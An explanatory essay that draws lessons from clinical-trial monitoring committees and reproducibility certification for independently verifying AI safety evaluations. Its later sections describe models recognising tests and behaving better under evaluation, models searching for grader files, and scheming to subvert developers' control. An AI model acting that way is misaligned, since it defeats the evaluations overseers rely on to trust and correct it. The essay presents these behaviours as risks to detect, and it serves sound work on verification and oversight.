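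FDA approved Contrave on September 10, 2014, and complained publicly that far more people had seen the results than the application required. According to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, FDA found that Orexigen had shared the results widely inside the company and with business partners. FDA decided that LIGHT could no longer settle whether Contrave met the 1.4 limit and required a second trial. It still encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT.

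On March 3, 2015, the results became fully public. Orexigen had applied for a patent on using Contrave to reduce cardiovascular risk, citing the early results as evidence. The patent office published the patent, and the company reported the figures to the US financial regulator. Orexigen's shares rose 32% that day, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). Steven Nissen, who led the trial, told BioCentury that the release was "strictly forbidden" and that the monitoring committee had not approved it.

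On the same day, the trial's statisticians finished the analysis at the halfway point. Most of the benefit had gone:

| | Events on placebo (4,450 patients) | Events on Contrave (4,455 patients) | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95%: 0.39–0.90) |
| Second quarter alone | 43 | 55 | – |
| Total at halfway | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7%: 0.57–1.34) |
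| Total when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (99.7%: 0.65–1.38) |

The totals come from Nissen and colleagues, and the second-quarter counts come from the trial leaders' announcement, which appeared in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*. The later intervals are wider partly because they allow for repeated looks at the data. After the first quarter, patients on Contrave had 84 events and patients on placebo had 65. This difference could also be chance, so the later figures don't show that Contrave is harmful, only that the first 94 events gave little support for a patent on protecting the heart.

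The academics leading the trial concluded that the release had ruined it. On May 12, 2015, they recommended ending the trial, and Orexigen and Takeda, which had taken over as sponsor, agreed. The academics also published part of the halfway analysis because they feared people would take Contrave to protect their hearts. Nissen told TCTMD that his group had not wanted to stop the trial but had no choice.

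LIGHT therefore never answered its main question. Nissen and colleagues expected a replacement trial to take at least three or four years. Even if LIGHT had been completed, its results might have been hard to interpret. Only 37.5% of the Contrave group were still taking the drug after a year, and a dangerous drug can look safe in a trial where most people have stopped taking it.

In an editorial accompanying the LIGHT paper, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty accused Orexigen of having "ignored the trial's data monitoring committee, and defied the FDA", a passage reprinted in The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims*. AJMC quoted their statement that approval on interim safety data is "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement". They warned that if companies kept breaking confidentiality, FDA might have to insist on complete safety trials before approving a drug.

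The committee itself seems to have followed the rules. Its chair, Thomas Fleming, co-developed the O'Brien-Fleming limits and knew better than almost anyone how unreliable early results are. But once the committee handed over the figures, their secrecy depended on the company that stood to gain most from publishing them.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement

Orexigen published a result too early. In March 2021 AstraZeneca got into trouble for publishing one that was out of date.

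On Monday, March 22, the company announced the first results of its American Covid vaccine trial. It reported 79% efficacy against symptomatic disease, meaning that vaccinated volunteers fell ill at about a fifth the rate of those on placebo. It also reported 100% efficacy against severe disease.

That night the trial's monitoring board complained to the company and to two US government agencies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). A few hours later NIAID made the complaint public in a statement, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*. NIAID said the board was concerned that AstraZeneca had used old information, which "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data", and urged the company to work with the board and publish current figures quickly.

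The statement did not include the board's efficacy figures, which became public when the *New York Times* obtained the board's letter. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reported that the board thought the efficacy was closer to 69–74%, and that the board accused the company of misleading the public.

AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from an interim analysis it had planned in advance, using data up to February 17. This defence has some merit, because fixing the date in advance prevents researchers from choosing to stop when the results look good. But Time reported that the board had already shared more recent information with the company. If so, AstraZeneca had reason to know that its planned figure was too favourable when it announced it, and it could have published the newer information as well.

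Three days after the first announcement, the company published its fuller analysis, which put the efficacy at 76%, three percentage points below the original claim but still above the board's range. The vaccine clearly worked, and the difference would hardly have changed anyone's decision to take it.

Some experts wondered whether the public dispute had been worth it. One, Evans, told Technology Networks' *An Unforced Error* (2021) that he was not very concerned unless the company was hiding a safety problem, which did not seem to be the case. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said he had been "sort of stunned" and called the board's letter "a rather harsh note", according to IFLScience. Many people were nervous about new vaccines that spring, and some may have remembered only that officials had questioned this one.

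Still, the board could not know how close the final figure would be to the first. It knew that newer data did not fully support the company's public claim, and that the FDA would soon have to decide whether to authorise the vaccine. AstraZeneca's board did more than any of the other committees discussed here to correct a misleading claim. It told the company and the government what was wrong, and the public had a corrected figure within the week.

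The board's harsh letter led to a public correction because the board also reported to NIAID, which was involved in the trial, had no vaccine of its own to sell in this dispute, and was willing to embarrass AstraZeneca. If the board had reported only to the company, the same letter might not have led to a public correction.

### "Don't Mess with the DSMB"

Sponsors can also make decisions that belong to the committee. Drazen and Wood (2010) complained about this in *Don't Mess with the DSMB*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. "Data and safety monitoring board" (DSMB) is another name for a data monitoring committee. Drazen and Wood thought it very bad behaviour for anyone involved in a trial to approach committee members about the trial.

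Drazen and Wood wrote that in more than one case a company had unblinded some of the data itself "rather than let the DSMBs exercise their important and appropriate responsibilities". The blogger Margaret Soltan, who quoted the main passages in *In the interest of thoroughness…* (2010), took this to mean that companies learned early that a trial was going badly and called it off before the damage became public.

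A company may have an innocent reason to look at the results by treatment group. If another study suggests that its drug is dangerous, it will want to know at once whether its own patients are at risk. But the committee already has them and can answer that question without telling the company anything else. Once the company has seen the results, even a decision to stop the trial for good reasons is open to suspicion.

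Drazen and Wood saw a "loss of faith" in the system. They blamed companies that had not given committees enough independence and worried that outsiders saw the committees as working for the sponsor instead of the volunteers. Soltan thought it odd that the people running a trial appointed the board that was supposed to watch them.

*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) found that experts broadly agreed that some trials need interim monitoring but still disagreed about how to do it.

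### How outsiders found out

NIAID made the AstraZeneca dispute public within hours. The LIGHT leak was obvious because Orexigen put the figures in a patent and a financial filing. Outsiders needed years and many old documents to work out what had happened in the Vioxx case.

The journal's editors noted the three missing heart attacks in a formal "expression of concern" years after publishing the article. Former Vioxx users sued Merck, and their lawyers questioned its witnesses under oath. In one deposition, posted by the law firm Kline & Specter, a witness named Dr Shapiro confirmed having looked at the VIGOR committee's minutes. NPR separately obtained Merck documents.

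David Bjorkman, another member of the committee, told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while he served on it or in the following year. Merck's documents showed that he had. He then checked his own records and found that he had given talks for Merck in the summer of 1999, which he said he had forgotten. He may well have been sincere, but if Merck had thrown the papers away, his first answer would probably never have been corrected.

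It matters who reviews the documents, because they don't settle every question. Merck's board paid about $21 million for a 20-month review of the company's conduct, led by the former federal judge John Martin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, Martin criticised some of Merck's marketing but concluded that its management had "acted with integrity". He may have been right, but a company can't expect its critics to trust an investigation it paid for.

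These cases are also little evidence of how often committees fail. They became public because of lawsuits, a patent and a government agency that was willing to speak up. If a committee gives in to pressure in a trial that nobody sues over, its minutes will probably stay private. It is just as hard for outsiders to find out when a committee talks its sponsor out of a bad decision. A survey of members could help, but it would depend on members admitting that they gave in to pressure, or on sponsors letting them discuss confidential meetings.

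Journals sometimes catch a problem before they publish a trial. COPE, which advises journal editors on ethics, describes a case in which editors doubted that a trial had adequate independent oversight. They considered publishing the paper with an editorial explaining their concerns. Their ethics board unanimously preferred to reject it, mainly because of the monitoring committee, and to inform the researchers' institution. The institution had not replied when the editors described the case to COPE.

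## What carries over from clinical trials to AI evaluations?

Like a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, an AI verification committee reads results that almost nobody else is allowed to see, but the two settings differ in most other ways.

| | DMC in a clinical trial | Verification committee for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The sponsor | The public |
| Timing | During the trial, early enough to stop it | Usually after the test |
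| Outcome | One fixed in the trial plan, such as death | Often a stand-in task with a threshold chosen by the developer |
| Comparison | A control group | Sometimes a control group, often only the threshold |
| Result the company hopes for | Usually a clear benefit | For a dangerous capability, usually a low score |
| Effort | The plan sets the dose | The score depends on elicitation |
| Recognition | A drug cannot recognise a trial | A model may recognise a test |
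| Secrecy | Normally ends with the trial | May be permanent |
| Later inspection | FDA can ask for the minutes and data | Depends on the developer's agreement or local law |

### Advising a sponsor and informing the public

A data monitoring committee (DMC) usually issues a one-sentence recommendation to continue the trial. The recommendation is deliberately uninformative, because the drug may be doing slightly better than the control, slightly worse or the same. An AI evaluation certificate that vague would be useless to the public, who need to know which claim the committee checked and what it found.

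A DMC can also protect patients by ending a trial, but most AI tests are over before an outsider reads the transcripts, so stopping limits have little use here. The reasoning behind them still applies, because each extra test is another chance to get a misleading result. If a developer tests five versions of a model and publishes only the most reassuring result, that result is more likely to be misleading than if the developer had tested only one.

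The difference in secrecy is more serious. DMC members know that the sponsor will eventually see everything and that FDA can compare their advice with the data. A transcript that contains a working recipe for a pathogen may stay secret permanently, so outsiders may never learn whether the committee was careful. An AI committee therefore needs a substitute for that later review, such as a second group allowed to reread some of its old cases. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms.

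### Looking for harm instead of benefit

Careless work usually hurts the sponsor of a trial that looks for a benefit, because a real benefit is harder to see when patients forget their pills or clinics record the wrong outcomes. In a dangerous capability evaluation, careless work can help the developer, since weak prompts, too few attempts and broken tools all lower the score. The closest medical comparison is a safety trial such as LIGHT, where a danger could have been missed because patients stopped taking their pills.

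In the LIGHT trial, the FDA asked Orexigen to rule out a doubling of the risk, not just to find "no significant difference". Ruling out a stated harm is a much better test, because a small, noisy study can easily find no significant difference but is unlikely to rule anything out. Google DeepMind's claim of "no significant uplift" for Gemini 3 Pro meets only the weaker test. In the company's later health studies, the model did not significantly strengthen people's views, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio extended to 1.32, so the data could not rule out an increase of almost a third in the odds. A committee could insist that developers report the upper limit of the confidence interval.

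Someone would still have to decide in advance, as the FDA did for Contrave, how large an effect is too large. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, and note that American states and the federal government have not yet settled or harmonised those criteria. For manipulation, even the outcome to measure is undecided, since Gemini 3 Pro's effect depended so much on the topic. A committee can confirm that the developer chose its outcome and threshold in advance, but those choices may still be wrong.

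Confidence intervals also don't account for elicitation. They reflect chance in who took part and how they responded, but not the possibility that an untried prompt would have worked better. A score with a narrow interval can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

### Adjudicators who don't know the treatment

Medicine has another kind of committee, the endpoint adjudication committee, whose work is closer to reading transcripts. It reads the records of individual cases and decides which ones count as, for example, a heart attack or a small stroke. The answer isn't always obvious, and doctors at different clinics may apply the definition differently. FDA expects the committee's members not to know which treatment a patient received, even if the patients and doctors do. FDA also advises against giving this job to the DMC, which has seen the results by treatment group.

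*Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* describes how adjudication worked in ADVANCE, a trial of blood pressure and blood sugar treatment in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors at 215 sites reported that 2,443 participants had suffered at least one of the main outcomes, which included heart attacks, strokes and kidney damage. The adjudicators confirmed 2,077 of these cases (85%) and found another 48 events by searching the trial's database.

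Adjudication hardly changed the result. The blood pressure treatment reduced the risk by 8% according to the doctors' reports (95% confidence interval −1% to 15%) and by 9% according to the adjudicators (0% to 17%). A 2016 Cochrane review of 47 trials, cited in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, also found no average difference between the two methods.

AI evaluations may still need adjudicators, because many lack the control group that protects clinical trials from errors that affect both groups equally. Suppose clinics report 200 events on a drug and 250 on placebo, and adjudicators reject 15% of each. The counts fall to 170 and about 213, but the ratio is still 0.8. Many AI results are plain counts, so the errors don't cancel out. In Gemini 3 Pro's hacking test, the decision about the two shortcuts directly changed the score.

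*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* also notes that adjudication may matter most when the people reporting outcomes know who received which treatment and mistakes are likely. A developer's staff are often in that position, because they may know which model they are grading and what score would cause trouble. A committee could read the hacking transcripts without seeing the model's name, the company's grades or the alert threshold.

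Hiding those labels isn't enough if the developer summarises the transcripts. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns that a researcher who knows the treatment may overstate or understate parts of a case when describing it to blinded adjudicators. A committee verifying an AI evaluation should therefore read the original transcripts.

An AI committee should also see more than the runs that the developer marked as successes. According to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, some committees review only the events that clinics report, some also review a further subset, and others review every participant. If an AI committee reads only reported successes, it can remove false ones but can't find any that the grader missed, which are the bigger worry for a dangerous capability.

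Readers may still guess information hidden from them, for example by recognising a model's writing style. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* gives a simple test of blinding for a trial with two treatments. If the blinding works, the assessor should not be able to name the treatment a patient received significantly more than half the time. An AI committee could test its own blinding in a similar way by recording its members' guesses.

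### cascad and the French payroll data

Adjudicators judge individual cases, but someone also has to check the calculations that turn their judgments into a published result. In France, the non-profit Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data (cascad) does this for economics and management research, including research on confidential data. It certifies that rerunning a researcher's code on the same data gives the same results.

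Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded cascad in 2019. Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* reports that attempts to reproduce published results in economics and finance have succeeded 14% to 52% of the time, depending on the study. The main causes of failure were bugs and missing code, data or information.

Some of the most useful French data, such as payroll and tax records, are available to researchers only through a secure data centre called CASD. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* explains how cascad checks work based on them:

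1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code, and a file listing the datasets and software used.
2. CASD sets up a temporary virtual machine, a separate computing environment that contains the code and the confidential data.
3. A cascad reviewer with official accreditation runs the code and compares the new tables and figures with those in the paper.
4. cascad sends the researcher a certificate, and the code and paper go into a public archive unless the researcher objects.

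Certification by the agency cascad should take at most four weeks. Cascad charges €500, and CASD charges another €2,000 for the secure environment after a project's first certification. CASD and cascad seal and archive the environment, including the data, according to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*.

In its first year, cascad certified *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2019), by Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray. They studied skilled French workers who started their careers in the technology sector during the boom of the late 1990s. At first, these workers earned 5% more than similar people in other sectors, but fifteen years later they earned 6% less. Hombert and Matray concluded that the skills these workers had learned early on had quickly lost their value.

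cascad's *Execution Report* describes the check. The reviewer had to find more disk space, because the files took up 233 gigabytes, and fixed a software error with one extra command. The report shows the original and reproduced results for all 12 tables and 4 figures, with orange boxes marking small discrepancies in five of the tables. cascad's *Reproducibility Certificate* (2019) gave the paper the top rating, "Perfectly reproducible", and mentioned the discrepancies, which were mainly rounding errors.

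Readers could now trust the calculations without seeing anyone's salary. They still had to judge whether outdated skills were the right explanation, because Pérignon keeps this kind of check entirely separate from evaluating a paper's scientific merit.

The same procedure would suit part of Google DeepMind's manipulation research. Anyone can recalculate the investment odds ratio from the published counts, but only a reviewer with access to the participants' answers could confirm the counts. The reviewer still would not learn whether better prompts would have made the model more persuasive.

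The AEA Data Editor's *When a reproducibility check turns into a replication exercise* (2021) describes another cascad case, involving a paper by Paul Piveteau that used confidential French customs data. The first attempt could not reproduce even the basic statistics, because the data the customs agency had deposited at CASD differed slightly from the data it had given Piveteau years earlier. After he helped adapt the code, most of the results came out similar, but one analysis, of wood exporters, could not be completed. Piveteau disclosed this in the paper's appendix.

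AI developers could easily create the same problem by replacing a model or losing the settings used in a test, so they need to preserve the evidence as soon as the test ends. The certificate also has to name the exact version tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would require a new review when a developer updates the model, and wouldn't let a finding automatically apply to a different use.

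Cascad's practice of publishing only successful checks would be a poor choice for AI. Under its *Guidelines for Authors* (2019), cascad posts the certificate, code and data only if the authors agree and the results reproduce accurately enough. The public archive therefore can't show how many authors tried and failed, just as Yudkowsky's page about the AI-box experiment left out the games he lost. When a journal requests the check, cascad sends its report to the journal's editor, who decides whether the paper can be published, so a failed check has consequences even if the public never hears about it.

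### When the model recognises the test

Clinical trials use blinding partly because patients may behave differently or report different symptoms if they know what they are taking. The drug itself doesn't need to be blinded, but an AI model reads the test and may infer from a fictional company or an unusually tidy puzzle that the situation isn't real. It might then refuse a request it would normally accept, or perform worse than it could.

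If a new model and its predecessor both behave unusually well during tests, using the predecessor as a control group won't reveal how either behaves with ordinary users. Blinded adjudicators and a reviewer like cascad's wouldn't detect the problem either, because the adjudicators would correctly record the good behaviour and the reviewer would correctly reproduce the score.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud worked in a similar way, except that people designed the deception. Its software detected official tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. An honest committee that saw every laboratory reading could still have certified the results, and measurements on ordinary roads were needed to expose the fraud.

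Transcripts may help if the model writes in its reasoning that a prompt might be a test. But the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Evaluators could also adapt the guessing test for blinded assessors by showing the model a mix of test prompts and real ones and asking which are which. If it does much better than chance, it can tell them apart, and its evaluation results may not reflect how it behaves in real use. If it doesn't, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may be hiding that it can.

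### What to borrow from medicine

The rules that protect a data monitoring committee (DMC) from its sponsor should carry over almost unchanged. They include a charter agreed in advance, an independent analyst, closed sessions and limits on financial ties. A committee at an AI company would be just as likely to have the Vioxx committee's problems, whatever it was reviewing.

A committee that verifies AI evaluations needs to issue a public certificate, as cascad does, rather than give private advice like a clinical trial's data monitoring committee (DMC). For reading transcripts, blinded adjudicators are a better model than the DMC. Neither certificates nor blinded adjudicators can replace a test that shows how the model behaves in ordinary use.

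A data monitoring committee (DMC) can concentrate on comparing the groups in a trial because other people are checking the data. FDA describes ethics boards that review the trial before and after it begins, and monitors who check individual patients' records and whether clinics are following the trial plan. An AI committee with equally distinguished members might have only the files that the developer chose to hand over, so it would be misleading to trust it because medical committees have a good reputation.

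Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

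## What must a committee check before it certifies a result?

Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new model manipulated the user in 12 of 400 test conversations, and a committee must verify the result. The rate is 3%, below the developer's alert threshold of 5%. A second AI model played the users, and an automated grader identified the 12 conversations. The developer won't publish the transcripts because they show which tactics worked.

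### Before the first conversation

Before the test starts, the developer registers its claim with the committee, including the exact model version, the prompts, the number of conversations, the definition of manipulation and the 5% threshold. Choosing any of these late could make the result look better than it is, as the late choice of a cut-off date did in the VIGOR trial.

The developer should also register in advance what each possible result would mean. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer for a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Their hypothetical developer treats a score below 60%, roughly what a novice with a science degree achieves, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has that skill, and calls for more testing.

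In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers declare the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer assumes that it has thought of the serious threats, that its stand-in task resembles the real danger, and that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, and they want regulators to halt development where the justification is inadequate. A committee can't halt development, but it can list the assumptions and state which ones it examined.

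### Freezing the record

When each conversation ends, the developer's computers should calculate a cryptographic hash of the transcript, which is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula gives 64 characters, whatever the length of the file. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

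The developer sends the 400 hashes to the committee straight away and keeps the transcripts. If a member opens a transcript months later and its hash matches, nobody has edited it. The hash doesn't reveal the conversation, although an outsider could guess the contents of a very short file and test the guess. Adding random characters to each file before hashing it prevents this. A second committee could use the same hashes to confirm that it was reading the same evidence.

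A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed. The blogger vrypan (2026), in *verifiable ai inference*, imagines a signed certificate that lists the model's name and the hashes of its input and output. Such a certificate puts the signer's reputation behind the claim that the model produced the output, but it doesn't prove that the model ran correctly.

Hashes also can't reveal a transcript that the developer deleted before hashing the rest. The committee could issue 400 conversation numbers before the test and require a record for each, even if the conversation crashed. It could then compare these records with the developer's computing logs. This would make deletion harder, but a developer could still run the whole test in secret beforehand and register only the prompts that gave a low score.

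*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outsiders lasting access to the same model, even after the developer has replaced it. Outsiders can then repeat the test, and the developer has less to gain from publishing only the runs that suit it.

### Drawing and reading the sample

The committee rereads all 12 conversations that the grader counted as manipulation, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 388. It should choose the 100 itself, and only after it has received the hashes. Otherwise the developer could edit the transcripts it expected the committee to read.

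To keep the reading blind, someone outside the group should shuffle the 112 transcripts and remove the grades, and at least two members should judge each transcript separately. Each reader would need about 15 hours at eight minutes per transcript, which is the average in one of McCaslin and colleagues' example answers. A second automated grader would be faster, but McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that such graders can recognise models from their own family and grade them more leniently.

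The committee then measures how well the graders agree. A simple percentage is misleading when manipulation is rare. A lazy grader who marked all 400 conversations harmless would agree with the developer on 388 of them, or 97%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the lazy grader, the agreement expected by chance is also 97%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

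The readers also need a rule for disagreements. In another model answer from McCaslin and colleagues, three graders discuss each disputed question for 15 minutes and drop it if they still can't agree, which removes 7% of the responses. That would be a bad rule for judging manipulation, because readers are most likely to dispute the subtlest cases. The committee could instead report two counts, one with the disputed conversations and one without.

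### What 100 clean transcripts rule out

Even if the members confirm all 12 cases and find no manipulation in the 100 random transcripts, the grader could still have missed cases among the 288 that nobody reread.

Imagine that it missed ten. The chance that the first of these is outside the sample is 288 in 388. If it is, the chance for the second is 287 in 387, and so on:

288/388 × 287/387 × … × 279/379 ≈ 0.049

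If there were ten missed cases, the committee would have had a 4.9% chance of finding none, and the chance would be lower with more than ten. With nine, it would have been 6.6%. The committee can therefore rule out ten or more missed cases at 95% confidence, but not nine, which puts the true count at no more than 12 + 9 = 21, or 5.25% of the 400 conversations.

This limit is just above the developer's 5% threshold, so the committee can't certify that the rate is below it, even though the grader may have made no mistakes. Another 21 clean transcripts would have been enough, since a clean sample of 121 lowers the limit to 19 cases (4.75%). The committee should work out the sample size from the threshold before it starts reading.

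| Random transcripts reread, all clean | Missed cases still possible | Highest true count out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 33 (8.25%) |
| 100 | 9 | 21 (5.25%) |
| 200 | 4 | 16 (4%) |
| 369 | 0 | 12 (3%) |

The committee has to read nearly everything to rule out even one missed case. Finding a single missed case in the sample of 100 would raise the limit to 28 (7%). Readers can also overlook cases of manipulation. If they notice only four out of five, there could be up to about 24 cases in all even when they find none in a sample of 100.

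These limits cover only grading mistakes in the 400 files. Suppose the developer had run 500 conversations and deleted 100, 60 of which were manipulative. The true rate would be 72 in 500, or 14.4%, but the committee would have seen the same 400 files and calculated the same 5.25%. Reading all 400 wouldn't have helped.

Checking the calculation also won't reveal weak elicitation. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics far more often when Google DeepMind instructed it to. A developer that left out such instructions could report the lower rate, and a committee could still confirm that the rate was calculated correctly.

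The definition of manipulation could also be too narrow. If it covers only false statements, a model can frighten people with true but one-sided facts without adding to the count. Committee members who apply the same definition will agree with the grader every time, giving a kappa of 1.

### Running the test again

A committee that has access to the model can rerun part of the test, say 100 new conversations with the same prompts. It should compare the counts, not the exact words, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that ordinary calculations also vary slightly with the software and with how the computer groups its work. If the underlying rate is 3%, eight or more cases in 100 conversations would occur only about 1% of the time, so a result that high would be a good reason to suspect that runs were missing.

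The committee should also try to get a higher score than the developer did. OpenAI notes that the setup around a model, which it calls the "harness", can change how the system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A committee that changed only the wording of the prompts could therefore miss a large effect from the harness. In a 2026 best-practice document, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, treats the harness and the design of the closed test environment as extra problems in testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools.

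The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported signs of this in 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. In the invented test, the committee could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, then compare the manipulation rates in cases with and without such remarks. A large difference would make the 3% manipulation rate hard to trust.

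There is no formula for deciding when elicitation is good enough. The committee can report how many days it spent, what it tried and the highest rate it reached. A rate well above the developer's would be clear evidence that the original test was too weak. Failing to raise the rate is more reassuring if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

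### Writing the certificate

For the invented test, an honest certificate might read:

> The committee has a record for each of the 400 conversations it numbered. It reread the 12 that the developer counted as manipulation and a random 100 of the others, and agreed with every grade. At 95% confidence, no more than 21 of the 400 (5.25%) meet the registered definition, so the committee cannot confirm a rate below 5%. It found 4 cases in 100 new conversations with the same model version. Using other prompts for three days, it reached a rate of 9%. It did not judge whether the definition covers every harmful form of manipulation, or test the model with real users.

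Describing the result only as "independently verified", as a company would probably prefer, would hide the 9%, which may be the most useful number in the certificate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly explains that when the company describes a model as "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

### The STREAM reporting standard

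The certificate would be much easier to interpret next to a detailed public report. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what such a report should contain. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and non-profit groups. It has 28 criteria in six groups. The last column below gives something that a verification committee could add in private:

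| Group | Criteria | The report should state, for example | The committee could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would rule the danger in or out | Read the test questions that the developer withheld |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and how well the graders agreed | Regrade a sample |
| Elicitation | 3 | How the tested version differs from the released one | Try other prompts |
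| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, and how uncertain they are | Look for missing runs |
| Comparison with people or another baseline | 5 | How the evaluators recruited and motivated the people | Check their qualifications |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone notable disagreed | Interview the people who disagreed |

A report scores one point for meeting a criterion fully, half a point for meeting it partly and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, not details in other papers. McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the scoring was consistent by having five people apply the draft criteria to two company reports, and then clarified the wording.

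Under STREAM, developers don't lose points for withholding hazardous details if they confirm that an independent party has them and that party provides a statement. A committee's certificate could serve as that statement. STREAM doesn't specify how the independent party should check the details, so without a procedure like the one above, the statement might only mean that the party had received a file.

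STREAM also measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can earn full marks if the report gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. The first version covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, but experiments with human participants would need additional rules.

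### Checking safety claims instead of scores

The 3% in the invented test becomes a safety claim only when someone argues that a model with this score is safe enough to release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, start with the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. A committee could work in the same way.

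Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on one form of this, a model that subverts the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo thinks that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

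1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

A committee would need different evidence for each claim. For the first, it would have to look at how the developer trained the model. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model isn't enough to assess scheming, and wants outsiders to examine earlier versions, the rewards used in training and the developer's response to any warning signs. The second claim depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

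The third claim is the hardest to establish because it contains the word "never", so a single real transcript of subversion would refute it. If a reviewer reads 10,000 random work sessions and finds no subversion, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company with ten million sessions could still have had about 3,000 attempts. The reviewer would need an automated search through all the logs, and finding nothing would be weak evidence unless the fourth claim is true. Evaluators could test the search by planting transcripts of known subversion and counting how many it finds, although real attempts might be better hidden than planted ones.

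Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would examine all four areas at OpenAI over four months. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This matters for claim-based assessment because "we found no subversion" means little if readers don't know where the evaluators could look.

### Proving which model answered

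All these checks assume that the transcripts come from the model named in the claim. A developer could test a tamer version, or release a different one afterwards, and the hashes would still match. Several technologies could help expose either substitution.

One approach is to record small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes. *TOPLOC* describes such a method, which lets a checker later detect a changed model or prompt with a fraction of the original computation. According to Solberg, the check is approximate and statistical, and the checker needs a copy of the model. A committee could run the check inside the company. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems presents CommitLLM as a compromise between fingerprints, which it thinks a cheat can fool, and full mathematical proofs, which it considers too computationally demanding for everyday use. CommitLLM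 is for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

With trusted hardware, a sealed part of a chip runs the program and signs a statement identifying the code that ran. The system could also number every conversation itself, which would make it harder to delete one unnoticed. But the committee would have to trust that the manufacturer built the seal properly and that nobody had broken it. Charnock and colleagues write that these systems also need to become more efficient for large computations, and that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

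A cryptographic proof requires no special chip and no second copy of the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype built with outside academics. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Like a hash, the commitment prevents the provider from changing the weights later without being caught. The provider then attaches a proof to each reply without revealing the weights. Roughly, the proof turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations and lets the checker test them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

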